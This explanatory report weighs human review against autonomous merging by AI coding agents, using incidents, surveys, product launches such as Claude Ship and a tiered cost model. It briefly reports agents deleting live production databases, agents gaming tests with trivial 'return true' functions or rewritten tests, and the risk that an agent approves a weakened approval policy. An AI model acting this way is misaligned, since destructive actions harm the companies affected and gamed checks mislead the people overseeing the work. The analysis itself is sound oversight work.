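Human review of every diff would not have saved the databases at Replit's customer or PocketOS. The table shows how far it could have helped in each case, and what changed afterwards:

| Case | Could reviewing a diff have helped? | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, the agent deleted live data directly | Replit separates development and production databases |
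| AWS Cost Explorer | Probably not, since the agent acted on the live system | AWS requires peer review for production access |
| Amazon's shop | No, if Amazon's account is right | In dispute |
| PocketOS | No, the agent deleted live data directly | Railway can undo deletions for 48 hours |
| Bun's regressions | Yes, but the review agents missed them | Bun's team fixed each one |

A person can also approve individual actions, as Kiro's default setting requires. This works only if the person understands what the action will do. At PocketOS, the agent treated the volume as part of staging, and a person who made the same mistake would have approved the deletion. Separate databases and reversible deletions are more dependable because they still work when both the agent and the person are wrong.

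Code review is still necessary when permissions are tighter. An agent that can't touch the live database can still write a faulty clean-up script, which can delete the same data if the company merges it and runs it with full access. Reviewing the diff protects the database in this case. An agent that can merge its own code therefore indirectly has whatever permissions that code has when it runs.

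### Why these cases give no failure rate

The deletions at Replit's customer, at PocketOS and in Antipov's report show that such accidents can happen with different models and products. They give no rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many accidents went unreported or how many sessions ended safely. These two invented situations would each produce three public reports:

| | Accidents rare, half become public | Accidents common, 1% become public |
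|---|---|---|
| Sessions with access to live data | 100 million | 1 million |
| Deleted databases | 6 | 300 |
| Public reports | 3 | 3 |
| Accident rate | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 3,300 |

The second rate is 5,000 times the first. A company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to report the accident, so the public cases are probably worse than average.

Reports of successes are also selective. Sumner set aside a week to test whether the model could port Bun and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he would probably have deleted the branch and written nothing. The port shows what agents could do in May 2026 with a very thorough test suite and an engineer who knew the code, but not how many similar attempts fail.

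The 19 regressions also do not give a defect rate for the port. They come to one per 28,000 lines of the original code, but Sumner counted them six weeks before the stable release, when far fewer people had used the new version.

Amazon could estimate a rate for its own engineers by counting how often they let agents change live systems, how often they made similar changes by hand, and how many outages followed in each case.

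## The dispute over merging code without human approval

Companies have to decide how much code agents may merge on their own, although nobody has published a reliable failure rate for such merges. A few teams have stopped reading code, while some people want a human to approve every change. Several researchers and vendors would let agents merge small changes that can do little damage and leave the rest to people.

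### A team that doesn't read its code

A team at the security software company StrongDM does not allow people to write or review code. McCarthy, who co-founded the company, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025 and explains how it checks its software in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). The team describes what a program should do, and agents write and test the code until it does that. McCarthy calls this a software factory.

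Ordinary tests weren't enough, because the agents took shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test with a function that only runs `return true`, or rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team therefore uses "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. In the online shop, a scenario might have a customer buy something for 100 euros, return it and get back exactly what they paid. This would expose the refund bug, which a test of the discount alone would miss.

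A language model judges whether each run of a scenario would satisfy the user, and the team tracks the share that would. This share can hide a serious fault. Suppose the shop runs 200 scenarios 50 times each. If the refund scenario fails every time and all the others succeed, 99.5% of runs (9,950 of 10,000) are satisfactory. The shop would have to look at each scenario's score to notice the problem.

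The agents also built imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these and simulate failures that would be dangerous in the real services. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*, Willison (2026) reports that the team tried to make each imitation fully compatible with popular software libraries written for the real service. That should catch many differences, but if an imitation is wrong in a way those libraries don't reveal, code could still pass every scenario and fail for customers.

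Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, but he says security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also objects to the cost. McCarthy advises teams to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it includes no figures for defects or incidents that would show how often the team's software fails.

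### Between full autonomy and universal approval

In 2025, GitHub defended the opposite view, describing the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". It now lets customers count the Copilot review agent's approvals toward the number they require.

Yang and colleagues take a middle position. They think the evidence supports merging without human supervision only for narrow pull requests with minor consequences. For consequential changes, they would use agents as additional reviewers and leave the final decision to an accountable person. They expect this boundary to move as models improve, and they advise each company to set it using data from its own code rather than benchmark averages.

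Anthropic now sells a product for this kind of policy. Claude Ship, launched on 23 November 2026, combines Anthropic's existing review agent with an agent that fixes problems in pull requests and another that can approve them. A team writes its approval policy in plain language and stores it in the codebase. If the policy permits it and the team has turned on GitHub's automatic merging, GitHub can merge a change without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

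Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security flaws, and it advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which the agent reports what it would have approved. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's own results. From June to September, its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%.

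If the team had merged exactly twice as many pull requests and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Both figures are lower bounds, so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen. Anthropic also describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the figures don't show what would happen without the other layers.

CodeRabbit, which sells a review agent, merges most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says he would send changes to payments, access rights or database structure to an engineer who owns that area (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*). CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who merge risky changes without asking for review lose the right to skip review until their record improves.

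The usual complaint about requiring human approval for every change is that it doesn't scale. *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a product executive at the software vendor Gearset, gives the example of a team whose agents raise its output from ten changes to 40. If a person must check every decision, the changes may just wait for review instead of waiting to be written. The executive wants agents to earn more freedom step by step, as a new employee does.

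### What developers report

Kerner reports on a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and has an interest in making review look like a problem companies need to solve.

Human review is still the norm, at least nominally. In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, though this doesn't mean that people review 82% of the code. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Many companies do both. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them must have given both answers.

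Only 14% of respondents said their organisation has clearly defined standards for these reviews and applies them consistently. Another 42% said their organisation applies its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decides for itself.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who used AI at work. Its best-known finding is that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. This figure includes everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trust the code, even those who somewhat agreed or had no opinion. The other headline figure, that only 48% always check AI-generated code before committing it, similarly leaves out the 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check.

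Thirty-eight percent of respondents said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits when developers distrust AI. Neither survey shows whether that distrust is justified, because developers who distrust AI-generated code give the same answer whether the code is good or bad.

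### How too much review can weaken review

Agarwal and colleagues used developers' opinions to build a theory of how agents change code review. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and took a sample of 3,100. Language models labelled the claims in the sample, and the researchers then decided by hand which causes and effects to include. The theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them. One chain of links forms a loop:

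1. Agents write more code, so each reviewer has more to check.
2. Reviewers read less closely, and some lose the motivation to do the job well.
3. They find fewer faults and learn less about how the code works.
4. Because they know the code less well, their later reviews are worse.

AI-written code can make the second step worse because its polished look makes reviewers less careful. Scepticism about AI makes them more careful but slower.

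Developers disagreed about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality and security. A review rule seems to slow merging if it covers every change, but it can speed merging up if it sends only risky changes to a person.

This theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers propose it for others to test. Public discussion overrepresents enthusiasts and vendors, and AI may have written some of the posts. But the loop is plausible and fits company records, which show a decline in human review. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also reports anecdotes that heavy review loads are burning engineers out and making their reviews worse.

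If the theory is right, requiring a person to approve every change could weaken the reviews that matter most. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 400 changes, which is six minutes each. If agents merged the 300 least risky changes, reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each of the other 100, provided the company kept all 40 hours for review.

A rule that humans must approve every change can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another vendor, in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Osmani thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. If so, whether a change gets reviewed may depend on how busy reviewers are rather than on how risky the change is.

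### Missed bugs and missing context

The most direct argument for human approval is that people catch bugs that agents miss. Agents also catch many that people miss, but the results on CRBugBench are a reason to use both rather than drop the human reviewer.

A stronger reply is that a recorded approval often involves little independent checking. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and edited it. Many of these developers had probably requested the change themselves. An approval rule is much more useful if the approver is someone other than the developer who requested or edited the change, and has time to read it.

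People may also know things that the codebase doesn't contain, such as a promise to a customer or the terms of a contract with a payment provider. This may be one reason agents did worse on private code. But human reviewers often lack context too. In LeadDev's survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do.

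The argument from context therefore supports approval by someone who knows the affected code, rather than by any available reviewer. Companies can also write down some of this knowledge. Yang and colleagues recommend giving review agents instructions and background information about the codebase, and suggest that future agents could build a memory from design documents and past incidents.

### Understanding and accountability

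A company that merges code nobody has read may later have nobody who can repair it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without it. The experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

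The best reply is that people can approve code without understanding it. In LeadDev's survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. Bodkin and colleagues agree that approval without understanding is meaningless, but conclude that companies should test understanding directly.

One proposal is to hold "comprehension audits" at companies that develop AI. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. An ordinary company could do something similar for its payment code, for example once a quarter. This would take much less time than requiring people to understand every pull request deeply, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents defects.

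Accountability is a separate concern. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's method makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person, while existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. A company can reply that it remains responsible for its software whether or not anyone reviewed the code, and that it can name a person to answer for a change without requiring them to read it. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) likewise says that companies are accountable for their code whether a person or an agent changed it.

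LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change, and only 14% chose the person who approved it. A company would benefit from deciding who is accountable before an incident occurs.

Naming a person as responsible for the code may also make that person more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation. But if the person has no time to check, the company can blame them for errors without making its code any safer.

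### Damage that a revert can't repair

If a faulty change breaks the layout of an online shop's website, the team can revert the change within minutes, but reverting can't undo a leak of customers' private data or recover money the shop has paid to the wrong people.

The best reply is that companies can limit the damage without human approval by releasing changes to a few customers first, keeping backups and delaying deletions. But some damage happens before anyone notices it, and backups can't undo a data leak. The risk of such damage is probably the strongest argument for human approval, although it applies to only a small share of changes.

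### Rules that require a second person

For some code, outside rules limit the company's choice. Under separation of duties, a common safeguard against fraud and error, whoever makes a change can't also approve it. Companies often apply this to software that affects their financial reports, as part of the internal controls that SOX requires. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, similarly requires that someone other than the author carry out manual reviews of a company's own code.

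An agent can't satisfy a rule that requires approval by a person. It might satisfy a rule that requires only an independent check, but it isn't clearly independent if the developer who requested the change also controls the agent. In the Japanese edition of its guide, GitLab recommends that companies always tie an agent's identity to the person who requested its action. On that view, when a developer's agent approves that developer's own request, only the developer has approved it.

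A company could argue that the second person is whoever wrote the approval policy, since the agent only applies it. That argument works only if the developer can't change the policy. Claude Ship's policy is a text file in the codebase, so a rule that lets agents approve all changes to text files might let an agent approve a weaker policy. Customers can also choose whether the author of a change counts as one of its required human approvers, according to Spargo in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. A company that needs separation of duties should exclude the author.

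It is uncertain whether auditors would accept an agent even with these precautions. US bank regulators' 2026 guidance on the risks of models doesn't settle the question. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Until the rules are clearer, companies should have a second person approve changes to code that the rules cover. Meta avoids the question by excluding code that falls under SOX from automatic merging.

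### A tiered policy for three changes

Under a tiered policy, the possible damage from a change determines who has to approve it. Anthropic's internal policy works roughly this way. Spargo reports that changes to written instructions may need no human approval, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two.

Whether a human review is worthwhile depends on how much damage it can be expected to prevent:

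$$B = d \times r \times C$$

Here *d* is the share of changes that still contain a defect after the agent's review, *r* the share of those defects that a person would catch, and *C* the average cost of a defect. Suppose *d* is 2%, *r* is 50% and a reviewer's time costs 60 euros an hour. With invented costs for the online shop, three changes compare as follows:

| | Documentation fix | Refactoring | Payments migration |
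|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Correct the help page on the discount | Move two copies of the discount rule into one function | Store order totals in cents instead of euros |
| Cost of a defect | €100 | €5,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected benefit of human review | €1 | €50 | €5,000 |
| Cost of human review | €5 (5 minutes) | €30 (30 minutes) | €360 (two people, 3 hours each) |
| Who approves | Review agent | One person who knows the refund code | Two people, including the owner of the payment data |

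If better agents reduced *d* to 0.4%, the benefit of reviewing the refactoring would fall to 10 euros, less than the review costs, but reviewing the payments migration would still be worth 1,000 euros. Better models are a good reason to automate more medium-risk changes long before the riskiest ones. The formula leaves out what reviewers learn from reading code, and an average cost isn't a sufficient guide when a single mistake could ruin the company.

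The documentation fix changes "above 100 euros" to "from 100 euros" on the shop's help page. A fixed rule should first confirm that the pull request changes only that page, because a coding agent could describe a larger change as a documentation fix. The review agent then compares the text with the code and approves the change. Changes to instructions for running live systems are riskier and should go to a person, because an outdated wiki contributed to one of Amazon's incidents.

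A refactoring should reorganise code without changing what it does, but this one also changes the refund for a 100-euro order from 100 euros to the correct 90. This happens because the refund code still contains the old rule, which is replaced when both copies are moved into one function. A reviewer who knows the refund code should notice this, ask for a test and find out whether the shop has already paid out too much.

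Some evidence also supports keeping people involved in refactoring more generally. Refactoring is meant to keep code easy to maintain, which human reviewers judge better than agents do. Yang and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5's advantage over other models was much smaller on refactorings. A company could still let an agent merge a very simple refactoring, such as renaming a variable within one function.

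The payments migration converts all past order totals from euros to cents. An agent might write this line:

```python
cents = int(total * 100)
```

The code correctly converts 100 euros to 10,000 cents, but it converts 19.99 euros to 1,998 cents, one too few. The computer stores 19.99 as a number slightly below that value, and `int` removes everything after the decimal point. Using `round` instead would fix it. If the shop's tests use only whole euro amounts, they will all pass. If the migration also deletes the old totals, the shop can no longer tell which orders have lost a cent unless it has a backup.

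The approvers should therefore split the migration into two pull requests. The first adds the new totals and keeps the old ones. Before running this change on the live database, the team tests it on a copy and checks every new total against the old one, which would reveal the missing cents. The second deletes the old totals a few weeks later and needs its own human approval, because the team can't easily reverse the deletion.

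Before the shop lets an agent merge even documentation fixes, it can use observe-only mode to compare the agent's decisions with those of its human reviewers. If the agent would have approved 300 such changes and people found nothing wrong with any of them, the true share of bad approvals could be as high as about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for help pages but not for payment code. The comparison also leaves out defects that both the agent and the reviewers missed, so the shop has to keep counting defects found after the merge. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track these.
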